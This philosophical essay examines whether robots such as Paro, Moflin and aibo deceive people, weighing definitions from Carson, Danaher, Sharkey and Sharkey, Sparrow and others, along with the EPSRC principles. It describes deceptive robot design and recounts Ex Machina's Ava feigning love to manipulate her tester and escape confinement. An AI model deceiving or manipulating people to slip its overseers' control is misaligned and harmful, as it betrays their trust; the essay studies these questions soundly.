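# Is deception by robots a present problem or only a future and fictional one?

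## What it means for a robot to deceive someone

Robot deception, or robo-deception, is a topic in the ethics of technology. It concerns robots whose words, behaviour or appearance give someone a false or misleading impression. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have debated it since the early 2000s. They disagree about what else deception requires, whether any robot now on sale deceives anyone, and whether such robots harm the people who live with them.

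Two cases show how widely robot deception can vary. In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, the head of a technology company has built Ava, a robot in human form, and keeps her locked up. He invites a young programmer, Caleb, to test her. Ava behaves as though she is falling in love with Caleb. He believes it and arranges her escape, and she walks out, leaving him trapped inside.

Paro is a Japanese robot in the shape of a baby harp seal. It has white fur over touch sensors, and it moves its head and flippers and cries softly when someone strokes it. Care homes give it to people with dementia, partly as a substitute for a pet they could not look after. In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) cite Paro as a well-known example of a social robot and note that some people find it soothing.

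Only some definitions of "deceive" cover both Ava and Paro. Ava has a plan, a victim and something to gain. Paro has no plan and nothing to gain, and if anyone does form a false impression of it, that person is probably also the one who benefits.

### The robots people meet

Most definitions of a robot combine a body, some sensing and some independence. In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher of NUI Galway calls a robot an embodied artificial agent, a programmed thing that can sense its surroundings, process what it senses and act on them. The international standard for robot vocabulary, ISO 8373:2021, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them (reproduced in the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics*, 2025). Siri and ChatGPT are not robots under either definition because they have no body. A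 remote-controlled arm is not a robot under the ISO definition because it lacks autonomy, and the standard classes it as a "robotic device".

A social robot is designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways, through speech, gesture, touch or expression. It need not look human; Paro, for example, looks like a seal. Social robots rely on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to nonhuman things. Nyholm and colleagues give the example of a child who says that her teddy bear is sad. An adult who apologises to a vacuum cleaner is also anthropomorphising.

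Vacuum cleaners and their relatives are in fact most of what people meet. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales of consumer robots in 2025 at almost 34.2 million. For a split by type one has to go back a year, to the federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025*, where machines for domestic tasks account for 97% of some 20.1 million sales in 2024. That leaves roughly 600,000 for everything else, companion robots and educational robots included. (Both totals come from samples of suppliers, and the federation warns against comparing one year's report with another's, so the gap between them is no measure of growth.)

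The companions are small and mostly furry. Casio's Moflin fits in one hand, wriggles and squeaks. Casio calls it a "smart companion with emotions like a living creature" and had sold more than 20,000 by the end of 2025, according to *Adorable, Approachable Androids?*, a feature on Japanese companion robots. The Straits Times' *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* describes Sharp's Poketomo, a palm-sized talking meerkat, and a Tokyo hospital that has been using Moflin to keep children company. Sony sold 20,000 of its current robot dog, aibo, in the first six months after its 2018 launch, but Japan Today's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy aibo* (2026) reports that the company will end sales in Japan once stock runs out.

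Robots for care at home are much rarer. The federation recorded 536 sales in 2024, and that class consists mainly of aids such as robotic wheelchairs and feeding arms, not companions.

The federation counts about 7,000 sales in 2025 of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm), which have bodies like Ava's. The count excludes humanoids for consumers. The federation adds that most current uses are specialised and often need a human to control the robot from a distance (teleoperation). Its secretary general told Reuters that research institutions, and companies gathering data to train AI models, bought many of these humanoids (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, The Straits Times, 2026).

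### Lying and deceiving

Lying is a narrower idea than deception. *Lying and Deception* sets out the standard philosophical definition, on which a liar says something she believes to be false and intends to deceive by saying it. Some philosophers no longer require the intent to deceive, but it is harder to drop the requirement that a liar say something. According to *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can lie by omission, because a lie needs a statement or an agreed signal that stands in for one.

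Paro cannot lie because it makes no statements. A talking robot does produce sentences, and some of them will be false. But a liar must also believe that what she says is false, so if a robot has no beliefs, it cannot lie.

Deception doesn't require a lie. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes the philosopher's account of deception, which includes true statements that mislead, actions that convey a false impression, and deliberate silence that lets someone draw the wrong conclusion. A householder who leaves a lamp on while she is away deceives burglars without lying to them. Most of what critics object to in social robots, such as eyes, whimpers, and a head that turns towards a voice, is deception of this kind.

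How much less it takes is where definitions diverge, and they do so on three points.

One point of disagreement is whether deception must be intentional. The philosopher Thomas Carson defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Ellin allows that it can be inadvertent, and biologists say that a harmless hoverfly's wasp-like stripes deceive birds, though the fly intends nothing. Danaher sees a particular problem with robots, because critics accuse them of misleading people about, among other things, whether they have intentions, beliefs and desires. A definition that requires the deceiver to have a mind therefore risks deciding whether robots can deceive before anyone has examined one. This problem may be avoided if the intention can be the maker's instead.

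Another question is whether deception must produce a false belief. Carson holds that it must, so an attempt to deceive that fools nobody is only an attempt, though a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Others require only that a signal be misleading in itself, whatever its audience believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also lists as an open question whether deception must aim at creating false beliefs or may consist in keeping people from true ones. This matters for a home robot with a camera that nobody mentioned to the owner, because she may have no belief about the camera at all.

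Definitions of deception also differ on whether the deceiver must benefit. Researchers who study animal signals often require an advantage to the sender. Danaher notes that in ordinary life the deceiver typically gains and the deceived typically loses, though a white lie can benefit both. Carson's definition doesn't require any benefit. If deception requires a gain at the other person's expense, Paro doesn't qualify unless someone uses it to exploit the patient. But comforting the patient would be enough to meet a looser requirement that the false impression serve some purpose.

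Ava meets the strictest version of every condition for deception. Whether Paro deceives depends on the definition, so two people can look at the same seal in the same care home and disagree without either having a fact wrong.

### Danaher's definition

Danaher starts from an account of robot speech that Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell published in 2017. In their view, every conversation has standing norms, which are shared expectations about its purpose and how the parties will conduct it. These norms usually favour truth, but sometimes tact comes first. Someone whose friend asks about a poem may reply that it must have taken a lot of work, and this evasion stays within the norms of friendship. A speaker deceives by breaking the standing norms to serve some other agenda. This can be done without saying anything false, for example by paltering, which means distracting a listener with an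 irrelevant truth.

Danaher extends this from speech to looks and movements. On his definition, robotic deception occurs when a robot uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations or norms people usually associate with such signals, and this serves an ulterior end traceable to the robot or a third party.

The signal may be a sentence or an anthropomorphic cue. A pair of eyes counts, and so does a sigh.

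The definition depends mostly on the broken expectation, which is also its least settled part. Usually the expectation is broken because the signal is objectively false or misleading. Danaher's wording does not require anyone to end up believing something untrue, although in his looser opening description the robot does create a false impression in those who deal with it. It is also unclear whose expectations count. Danaher refers to those that "we usually associate" with a signal, but a robotics student who hears Moflin squeak expects a small loudspeaker, while a four-year-old may expect an animal. If most people have never handled a certain kind of product, there may be no usual expectation to violate.

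Deception differs from error because it serves an ulterior goal. A robot vacuum cleaner that reports a clean floor because dust has covered its sensor is wrong, but it isn't deceiving anyone. Danaher finds nothing mysterious in a robot having goals, since even a simple algorithm is set up to reach a certain output. He thinks it matters more whose goals they are. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with a handsome young man whose letters another man has written. A robot's signals may likewise serve the goals of a designer, a manufacturer or a government.

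Ava's end, escape, is her own, although this is not clear-cut, because her maker had confined her specifically to see whether she would use Caleb to get out. Paro serves the ends of the company that built it and the staff who hand it over. Danaher's definition can cover a toy because it includes the words about a third party, without which it would cover few robots outside fiction.

He then sorts robotic deception by what the signal is about.

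- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. Danaher's example is a medical robot that gives a patient a misleading picture of her health in order to tempt her into treatment she does not need.

- Superficial state deception is a signal of some capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. A robot pet that seems pleased to see its owner, and feels nothing, is the household case.

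- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the robot has. Danaher borrows his example from Margot Kaminski and colleagues: a robot turns its eyes away from someone, as a polite person would, while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Earlier writers tended to group the last two kinds of deception together as "dishonest anthropomorphism", the use of human-like features to mislead people about what a robot is or does. Danaher separates them because either can occur without the other. A robot may appear to look at someone when it cannot see. Another may have eyes that work as they appear to, but also have a hidden second camera.

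He thinks external state deception raises no ethical question that human deceit does not already raise. He mostly declines to call superficial state deception a form of deception, because of a view he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that consistent outward behaviour is enough to warrant treating a robot's apparent feelings as genuine for ethical purposes. He regards hidden state deception as the serious kind, a form of betrayal. Many critics of robot pets would reject this ranking even if they accepted his categories, because the pretence of affection is what troubles them.

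### The fourth principle of robotics

Much of the dispute goes back to a short piece of British guidance. In September 2010 two UK research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its arts and humanities counterpart, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The group drafted five principles for those who design, sell and use robots and put them online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) formally published them in *Principles of Robotics*. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the group had little guidance and no obligation to produce anything, and that the academics wanted something to show for their time.

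The fourth principle comes in two versions. The semi-legal version reads: "Robots are manufactured artefacts. They should not be designed in a deceptive way to ..." The version for a general audience opens with the same four words but continues: "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users."

The general version lets a manufacturer create an illusion of feeling as long as nobody exploits it, while the semi-legal version also requires transparency. In their commentary, Boden and colleagues accept that a robot may sometimes give the impression of real intelligence, and that this can even be desirable, provided that anyone who owns or deals with the robot can find out what it really is. They want people to be able to "lift the curtain", an image from *The Wizard of Oz*. The commercial abuse they have in mind is a manufacturer waiting until a family has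 grown attached to a robot toy, then claiming that the toy has needs that cost money.

They also admit that this rule was the hardest to phrase and that applying it would take more thought. They tentatively suggest visible bar codes and a public register of what each robot does. A register might well help a parent choosing a toy, but it would do little for a woman with advanced dementia who has Paro in her lap, and she is surely among the vulnerable users the principle was meant to protect.

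The principle also attributes any deceit to the robot's design, because Boden and colleagues hold that robots are tools and that responsibility always lies with human beings. British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporated the principles in 2016. *Vulnerable users* (2017), a reply in *Connection Science*, which also published the principles, questions whether the fourth principle is correct about the nature of robots and their relationship with people.

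Whether robot deception is a present problem therefore involves three questions. The first is whether a robot can deceive. If that takes an intention of the robot's own, Ava is the relevant case and Paro is at most an instrument of its makers. If a maker's purpose is enough, robots may have been deceiving people since Sony's first aibo in 1999. The second is whether anyone is deceived, which is a matter of fact about owners, patients and children that no definition can settle. A man who talks to Paro may think it is alive, may be playing along, or may never have considered the point. The third is whether the deception matters yet. Someone could accept that robots deceive people and still think the harm is slight or the robots too few, or deny that Paro deceives anybody and still worry a good deal about the camera in the vacuum cleaner.

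## The case that the worry belongs to future and fictional robots

Some people would settle all of this in the robots' favour. They grant that Ava deceives Caleb, and deny that Paro, Moflin or a vacuum cleaner does anything of the kind to anybody. No single author seems to make their case in full. Philosophers have argued for some parts of it, roboticists and journalists for others, and several of them would reject a part that somebody else supplied. The whole, assembled from their work, runs roughly like this:

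1. To deceive someone is to intend her to believe something false, which takes some grasp of what she believes already.

2. No robot now in use has intentions of that kind.

3. A robot deceives people only if they take it for a real person or a real animal, and hardly anyone does.

4. The vivid cases of deceptive robots come from films, or from speculation about future AI.

5. Attention to those cases comes at the expense of the safety, privacy and reliability of the robots that exist.

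The conclusion of this argument is that deception is a problem with future and fictional robots, and that people who make, buy or regulate today's robots should worry about something else.

### A deceiver needs an aim

Nordgren (2017) gives an example of deception from ordinary care in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*. A patient refuses her medication, so a carer crumbles the pills and hides the pieces in her food. This is deception only because the carer knows what the patient will believe about her dinner and wants that belief to be false.

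Paro, a robotic seal used in dementia care, would cry just as softly for the engineer who built it as for a patient. Its responses don't depend on what the patient thinks, so it cannot be trying to make her think something else.

Boden and colleagues, who drafted the British principles, regard every robot as a tool, and they reject Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics partly because those laws instruct robots as if they were people. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) oppose the sceptical case in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, arguing that deception needs no intention. But they agree that a robot can do only what people have programmed or trained it to do, and they say the same of laboratory robots built to mislead. Prescott (2017), the main dissenter, objects in *Robots are not just tools* that the principles treat claims about what robots are as axioms. But a robot could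 be more than a tool without intending to deceive anyone.

Paro is an easy case, but a companion robot that runs on a large language model can tailor what it says to the person it is talking to. It is much less clear whether this means the robot understands what the person believes, let alone wants the person to believe something false.

Premise 1 also leaves open who must have the intention. If a company can use a robot to deceive its customers, it does not matter that the robot lacks a mind. The two papers that critics most often have to answer on this subject are about makers' intentions.

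### Sorell and Draper on Paro

Both papers appeared in the journal *Connection Science* in 2017. In *Designing and Implementing Transparency for Real Time Inspection of Autonomous Robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) recall the occasion, a 2016 symposium for the fifth anniversary of the principles, followed by a special issue.

Tom Sorell helped to draft the principles, but by 2017 he had doubts about three of the five. In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, Sorell and Draper (2017) find tensions between privacy and safety, and express "some scepticism" about how the fourth principle applies to robots that might deceive vulnerable users. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, they argue that deception requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and that the relevant false belief is that the robot is a real human or animal. Paro can comfort people without anyone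 intending them to believe that it is a real seal, so on this argument using Paro involves no deception.

Sharkey and Sharkey themselves say that Paro's makers wanted a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet, and did not mean to pass it off as a seal. The reported benefits are substantial. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* lists studies that found less agitation and depression among people with dementia, and better communication between patients and day-care staff. The comfort doesn't seem to depend on believing the robot is a real animal. *Sociology of emotion and affect*, a journal editorial, describes research by Persson and colleagues in five Swedish dementia homes, where some residents thought a robot pet was real and others thought it was fake. Which they believed did not necessarily change how they behaved with it.

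The argument is weak where it moves from "Paro can comfort people without a false belief" to "Paro involves no false belief". The Swedish homes had some residents who thought the animal was alive and some who did not. For those who did, the belief may matter to the treatment. Redmalm et al. note in *Robot Dilemmas* that correcting it can work against the robot's intended purpose. A nurse who sees the mistake and says nothing has not created the belief, but she has a reason to leave it in place. It is unclear whether Sorell and Draper's definition covers her.

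More strangely, their definition excludes the fourth principle's own central example, the family attached to a robot toy with expensive "needs". The drafters wanted to protect this family, but its members may know that the toy is a toy. Nobody has persuaded them that it is a real animal, so if the definition is taken literally, they have not been deceived.

Sorell and Draper add a second test, for when deception is wrong. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, they think deception is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate someone into serving the deceiver's interests. This test would excuse a nurse who lets a frightened patient believe for an afternoon that Paro is a real seal, but not a company that did the same to sell accessories. Sorell and Draper's doubts are about what Paro does to people now, and their test doesn't depend on future robots, which is one reason to be careful about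 citing them in support of the whole sceptical case.

In *Vulnerable users*, Collins criticises the wording of the fourth principle. Collins considers the ban on deceptive design and the demand for transparency separately, and finds both "fundamentally flawed" because nobody has defined "deceptive", "vulnerable" or "machine nature". Sharkey and Sharkey also attribute to Collins the argument that people who develop animal-like robots do not intend to convince users that the robots are alive.

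Most makers very likely do not intend to deceive anyone. But the lack of an agreed definition of "deceptive" helps the sceptic less than it seems to, because without one nobody can say that Paro is not deceptive either. Whether the makers are innocent also depends on what counts as intent. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study with older adults, treats deception as intentional when the deceiver is aware that a feature will raise false expectations. By that test, a company that gives a toy a whimper, knowing some buyers will think the toy is sad, deceives them intentionally even if it only hoped to amuse them.

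### Hardly anyone takes a robot for a person

The sceptics' opponents concede the most on whether people mistake robots for humans or animals. Sharkey and Sharkey agree that people rarely do, except under limited conditions such as a very short glimpse. A professional caregiver interviewed for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* thought that a client without advanced dementia would know that Pepper, a humanoid robot, was not a real person, even if it spoke in the voice of the client's relative.

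The qualification about dementia is important because people with dementia are the market for Paro. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) analyses interviews with 22 staff and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. One interviewee described a resident who would not let go of a robot pet, and "another couple of ladies" who thought it was real and wanted to hold it. Interviews like these cannot show how common the mistake is, but they do show that "hardly anyone" may be true of the public without being true of the residents of a particular nursing home.

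A deeper problem with Premise 3 is that it counts people as deceived only when they take a robot for a real person or animal. Caleb knows that Ava is a machine, because her maker tells him so and her mechanical parts are in plain view. His mistake is believing that she loves him. Under Premise 3, then, Ava does not deceive Caleb, and the sceptic can no longer cite the one case of robot deception that everyone had agreed on.

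The sceptic can repair this by widening the premise to cover false beliefs about a robot's feelings, but then she has to show that those are rare too, which is much harder. Critics of robot companions usually have such beliefs in mind. *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence* sets out their reasoning and rebuts it. The critics argue that an affective relationship presupposes that the person believes the robot has emotions, and that because it has none, she has been deluded or has deluded herself. The paper replies that at least one premise in each such argument is unconvincing or debatable. That reply would answer the charge of deception, but it is a separate argument, and the observation that nobody mistakes Pepper for a person does not support it.

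### What the films supply

Fictional deceivers tend to have three things that robots in shops lack: a hidden plan, speech fluent enough to carry it out, and usually a body that people respond to as they would to a person's. Ava has all three. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, doesn't need a body because the crew already trust its voice.

Films also show the audience whether a robot was deceiving someone. Viewers of *Ex Machina* can be sure that Ava was using Caleb because they see her walk away from him. People who meet a real robot get no such confirmation, and those who take the film as their model of robot deception may look for a concealed mind when it would be more useful to look at the company's sales plan.

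*Social Robots for the 21st Century* (Ullrich and Butz, 2016) shows how easily people use films in place of evidence. Ullrich and Butz write as two colleagues emailing about the future of robotics. The sceptic, Andreas, asks when anyone last had a trusting relationship with a machine, and his examples are *2001* and *Ex Machina*. He calls social robots overhyped, insists that "deep AI will never happen", and closes by describing the exchange as fun but futile speculation.

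Some of this is out of date. Systems such as ChatGPT now produce fluent speech, and a manufacturer can put one into a toy. Robot bodies are further behind, and a robot having its own hidden plan is the most doubtful of the three.

The other correspondent, Daniel, describes a robot very unlike Ava. His group made a video of Miserable Murphy, a small robot they had designed to keep anxious children company in a doctor's waiting room. Adults who watched the video were amazed by Murphy's seemingly intelligent reactions. They did not realise that the group had scripted those reactions and that the children were not real patients. Murphy gave them a false impression without planning to and without being especially fluent.

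An undated opinion column in UnHerd also supports both sides. It says that androids like those in *Ex Machina* and the television series *Humans* are a long way off, and that anyone worried about technology and sex should worry about internet pornography first. But it also discusses HitchBOT, a cartoonish Canadian robot that could smile, wink, talk a little and stick out its thumb. In 2014 HitchBOT crossed Canada in under four weeks by getting lifts from strangers. When someone tore it apart in Philadelphia the following year, many people were upset. The column concludes that a robot doesn't have to be convincingly humanlike to win people's devotion. This counts against assuming that a robot needs Ava's abilities to deceive people, though it doesn't show that HitchBOT deceived anyone, since its admirers presumably knew what it was.

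### Whether the subject takes attention from others

Roboticists have complained for years that fiction shapes what people fear. Boden and colleagues write that science fiction and media images have dominated the public's idea of robots. They thought fear-mongering had already happened and said they would contact journalists who published erroneous accounts. BCS's *Ethical robotics* reports a similar complaint from Alan Winfield, another of the drafters, that the media often present robots as part of an evil takeover, with help from the *Terminator* films.

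Robots do raise real, more mundane concerns. Boden and colleagues mention a care robot that gathers information about a patient around the clock and sends it to a hospital. They also mention outsiders hacking into robots, and they want safety tests like those for household appliances and children's toys. A parent choosing a robot for a child has good reason to ask about privacy, security and safety before asking whether the robot is plotting to deceive anyone.

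Care home staff seem to have similar priorities. Koh and colleagues observe that philosophers' arguments about deception "appear to manifest less strongly" in practice. They cite two earlier studies in which a few relatives and staff feared that robot pets infantilise people with dementia, while others thought the improvement in mood mattered more.

None of this shows that one concern displaces another. The British principles cover weapons, privacy, safety, deception and legal responsibility in a single document. A systematic review summarised by Koh and colleagues sorts the ethical arguments about care robots into seven domains. One covers deception, dignity and objectification, and the other six include privacy, safety and fair access. It is not obvious from this list that worry about deception has taken attention away from those subjects.

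A worry prompted by a film can still be worth taking seriously. Boden and colleagues, though impatient with the press, advise roboticists to address the concerns of science fiction writers along with everyone else's.

### What would have to change

Even if the sceptic is right about every robot now on sale, each part of her case implies something about when the worry would start to apply.

- For the robot itself to intend a deception, it would need some representation of what a person believes, and a goal that her being wrong would serve. It would also have to choose its signals for that reason. One sign would be that it changed its behaviour when she stopped being fooled. If a maker's intention is enough, the robot needs no new ability at all, and a decision at a product meeting would do.

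- For ordinary adults to take a robot for a person, its skin, voice and movement would have to survive hours of close contact. A robot could pass for a small animal with much less, particularly with someone whose memory and judgement are failing. For people to believe that it cares about them, it might need only to respond at the right moments.

- For the subject to deserve attention beside privacy and safety, the robot need not improve. Somebody would have to document harm to identifiable people from robots that they actually use, on a scale that bears comparison.

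Much of this is a matter of degree, and several of the thresholds depend less on the robot than on who is holding it.

### How far the argument reaches

The two parts of the argument are independent, so a good objection to one leaves the other intact. If a maker's intention is enough for deception, a company cannot excuse itself by pointing out that its robot has no mind, but it can still reply that its customers know what they bought. If some nursing home residents do take the robot seal for a living animal, the company can answer that it never meant them to. A critic who accepts Sorell and Draper's definition therefore has to establish both the intention and the false belief in the same case.

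The claims about films and attention could both be true even if robots were deceiving people in every care home in Japan, because an invented case is not evidence for or against real ones. At most, the claims show that the subject deserves less time than it gets.

The argument is weakest in its final step, from "present robots do not deceive" to "worry about something else". One of the Irish interviewees described a resident whose attachment to a robot pet had disrupted her daily routine. Suppose the resident thought the pet needed her, and nobody had intended her to think so. On a strict definition she has not been deceived, but her routine is still disrupted, and the people who gave her the robot still have to decide whether to take it away. To dismiss her case, the sceptic would need a sixth premise, that a false impression can be objectionable only if it results from deception. That is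 hard to believe, since we routinely hold people responsible for carelessness as well as malice.

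## The case that present robots already deceive

Sharkey and Sharkey, two computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, would say that a nursing home resident who wrongly believes a robot pet needs her has been deceived, whatever anyone intended. Several philosophers had already reached much the same conclusion through different arguments. On their view, robots simpler than the fictional Ava already deceive people, and have done so for about as long as companies have sold robots as companions.

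### From the deceiver to the deceived

Sharkey and Sharkey's account of deception starts with the person who ends up with the false belief, whereas most definitions start with the deceiver's intention. Sharkey and Sharkey draw on the philosopher Sissela Bok, who thinks that lying requires an intention but deception does not. Someone who gives a traveller wrong directions because she is tired or misinformed has not lied, but on Bok's usage the traveller may still have been deceived. Many English speakers would call him unlucky rather than deceived, so the argument can't rest on Bok alone.

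More support comes from animals. The peppered moth has a speckled form and a black form, and the black one has come to dominate in polluted areas because it is harder for predators to see. Lizards and sharks feign death. Some birds and fish perform displays that draw attention away from their young. As with the hoverfly's stripes, none of this is intentional, and researchers call it functional deception.

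The moth's colour spread because it fooled birds, so these cases involve more than a mistake by the predator. A robot's whimper could have a similar history. Suppose a company tries out several sounds and keeps the one that makes people want to pick the robot up. Even if nobody at the company wanted to create a false belief, the sound is in the product because of its effect on listeners.

Their human example is doll therapy. Some care homes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia, to prompt memories and conversation. The manufacturers designed the dolls for children, but many patients come to believe theirs is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed so it can sleep.

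Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that a robot deceives if its appearance and behaviour create the illusion that it feels, cares or understands. This conclusion depends on the premise that robots have no feelings now and will have none in the foreseeable future. Sharkey and Sharkey consider some of these deceptions harmless fun, and would judge the rest by their effects on people, not by the maker's motives.

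### Two false beliefs

Sharkey and Sharkey worry about people believing that a robot has feelings and cares about its user. They also worry about people overestimating how much a robot understands and thinking they can safely leave decisions to it. They imagine a robot minding a child who picks up a pair of scissors. The robot would have to work out whether she was starting a craft project or about to poke them into a toaster, and no programmer could anticipate every situation of this kind. Image recognition has improved a lot since they wrote, but children's behaviour is still hard to predict. A robot in a classroom might have to decide what counts as bad behaviour, or whether a pupil is ready to learn something.

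These beliefs often belong to different people. The child may think the robot likes her, but the person who thinks it can run a classroom is more likely to be an official with too few teachers and a shrinking budget.

The belief about competence is also much easier to check. Anyone can test whether a robot notices the toaster, but there is no agreed test for whether it likes the child. Danaher's ethical behaviourism treats consistent behaviour as sufficient evidence of feeling, so a critic who accepted his view would have to drop most of her complaint about affection. She could keep the complaint about competence, because a robot's behaviour will show if it cannot tell the two situations apart.

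### Older arguments about robot companions

Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, objected to robot pets when few were on sale besides Sony's early AIBO dogs and some cheaper toys. He conceded that AIBO was made of hard plastic and walked like a machine, and he suspected that most of its 90,000 or so buyers thought they were getting a cool toy. But Sony promoted it as a true companion with "real emotions and instincts", and researchers were proposing robot pets for lonely old people.

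Sparrow argues against that proposal by comparing robots with real pets. Much of what people value in a dog depends on its having experiences, such as being glad to see them. Anyone who loves a robot dog as she would love a real one must therefore believe, at some level, that it loves her back. This belief is false because a robot has no experiences. Sparrow thinks people have a weak duty to themselves to "apprehend the world correctly", and that an owner who neglects it is more foolish than wicked. He is harder on manufacturers, who act wrongly if they intend the delusion and may do so even if it is only a foreseeable result of their design.

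Sparrow's claim is doubtful where it relies on the phrase "at some level". He accepts that owners will consciously know they have bought a machine. But if an owner sincerely says she loves it as she loved her dog, he infers that she subconsciously holds a mistaken belief. It is hard to see what she could say or do to show that she had no such belief.

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, applied the argument to aged care and stated the duty more bluntly: "We have a duty to see the world as it is." But they gave more weight to the point that most people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are. An old man who is happy because he thinks a robot cares about him does not have what he wanted, just as he would not if a virtual reality machine convinced him that he had a busy social life. They argue that deliberately deceiving him in this way treats him as an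 object to be managed, even if the aim is his happiness.

This second argument works better for people with dementia. It seems odd to say that someone who can no longer see the world accurately, with or without a robot, has a duty to do so. But before she became ill, she may have had firm views about whether she would want a machine to persuade her that it was fond of her. Sparrow and Sparrow suggest finding out what older people want by giving a representative group time, expert advice and a choice between robots and realistic alternatives, and they doubt that the group would choose robots.

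Robot pets may soon be an approved medical treatment. According to UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), a company called Tombot wants its robot dog, Jennie, to be the first to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as a treatment for people with dementia.

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT who has studied AIBO and Paro, argues that robots trick people into thinking a relationship is mutual by crying or expressing concern. Danaher quotes her as saying that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love", although she allows that simulated thinking might be genuine thinking. In a lecture covered in Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she said that people had come to enjoy companionship without the demands of friendship.

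Her recent book goes further. The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy* quotes her as saying that a program deceives whenever it says "I". That seems too strong, since a satnav that says "I have found a faster route" misleads nobody about anything that matters. She also draws a more useful contrast between a driver who names her car, projecting a personality onto it, and machines that behave in ways that pressure people to treat them as sentient and caring.

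Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, notes that people who use robots often misunderstand how they work, and that some users, such as children with toy robots, tend to greatly overestimate them. If the misunderstanding is serious enough, someone might accuse the manufacturer of deceiving them. Matthias doesn't think such deception is always wrong, and sets out four criteria for when it is permissible. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, he also argues that it can be "foreseen but not intended". For example, a company may only want to amuse a child but still be able to predict that she will think her robot pet is alive.

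### A toy that says "I love you"

Matthias's example of deception is a machine that says "I love you". Suppose a soft robot says this whenever a four-year-old hugs it. The company that made it wanted to entertain her. She believes the robot loves her and tells her mother so.

| Account | Does the toy deceive her? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intention-based (Carson) | No. Nobody was trying to make her believe it. | Evidence that the company wanted children to believe it, perhaps because believers ask for more accessories. |
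| Sharkey and Sharkey | Yes. She believes that it loves her, and it does not. | Discovering that she was only pretending. |
| Danaher | Probably not. The words are not deceptive merely because a robot produces them. | Other behaviour by the toy that contradicts the words. |

Matthias would be stricter than Sharkey and Sharkey. He holds that the sentence necessarily involves deception because the machine lacks the state of mind the sentence expresses, so it would apparently still involve deception if the girl were pretending.

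For Danaher, the toy's words are a signal, and they serve an end, if only the company's wish to sell toys. Whether they also violate the expectations people attach to such words depends, in his view, on how the robot behaves the rest of the time. If the toy said "I love you" and then acted against the girl's interests, he would call it a false friend. If it said its line and did little else, he would call its affection incomplete, which he does not count as deception.

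It isn't always clear which of these descriptions fits. If the girl falls over and cries and the toy stays silent, it could be that the toy has no response for crying, or the silence could be evidence against what it told her. Danaher says that a pair of painted eyes should not convince anyone that a robot can see. One recorded sentence is not much stronger as evidence, though it may still convince a four-year-old.

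The accounts also require different kinds of investigation. Someone using Carson's definition would want to read the company's emails, Sharkey and Sharkey would need to know what the girl thinks, and Danaher would need to study the toy for a few weeks.

Their verdict, like Sparrow's, would change if the toy really loved her. Sparrow says his arguments would no longer apply if anyone succeeded in giving a robot a real personality. The sceptic expects robots to start deceiving people once they have minds, while Sparrow thinks companion robots could stop deceiving people at that point.

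### Dolls, clouds and vacuum cleaners

The doll example creates a problem for Sharkey and Sharkey. If a baby doll deceives the patient who gives up her bed for it, then toyshops are full of deceptive objects and there is nothing special about robots. Even clouds might count as deceptive, since a man who mistakes an oddly shaped cloud for a flying saucer has a false belief caused by the cloud's appearance. Prescott has a related worry about the Sparrows. If no robot can be a genuine companion, then every companion robot is deceptive, and someone could use the British principle against deceptive design to condemn them all.

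The claim could be narrowed to cases that someone should have foreseen. Sharkey and Sharkey say that developers and sellers bear some responsibility for a harmful deception if they should have foreseen it. They use foreseeability only to assign blame, but it could also help decide whether anyone was deceived. A cloud mistaken for a flying saucer would then not count as deception, because nobody made the cloud and so nobody should have foreseen the mistake. A company that makes dolls for children may never have thought about dementia wards, but a care home that gives the dolls to residents today should know what some of them will believe. On this test, the same doll would deceive people in the care home but not in the nursery, which seems about right.

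But foreseeability alone is too broad a test for deception. People become attached to robot vacuum cleaners, and even to remote-controlled bomb disposal robots, and some of them may come to think that the machine has moods. Manufacturers can foresee this from published research, but it would be strange if a plain robot vacuum became deceptive when someone published a study of its owners.

Considering what a behaviour is designed for helps to exclude the robot vacuum cleaner as a case of deception. It moves as it does in order to clean the floor, whereas Paro's cry has no function apart from its effect on whoever hears it. Turkle made a similar point in 2011, in a passage that The Society Pages quotes: people build robots to do things that make us feel as though the robots have emotions. The moth's colouring differs from the cloud's shape in the same way, because the moth has its colouring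 because of its effect on birds. But design isn't enough by itself either, since it would also include the toyshop doll, whose face is designed so that children will treat it as a baby.

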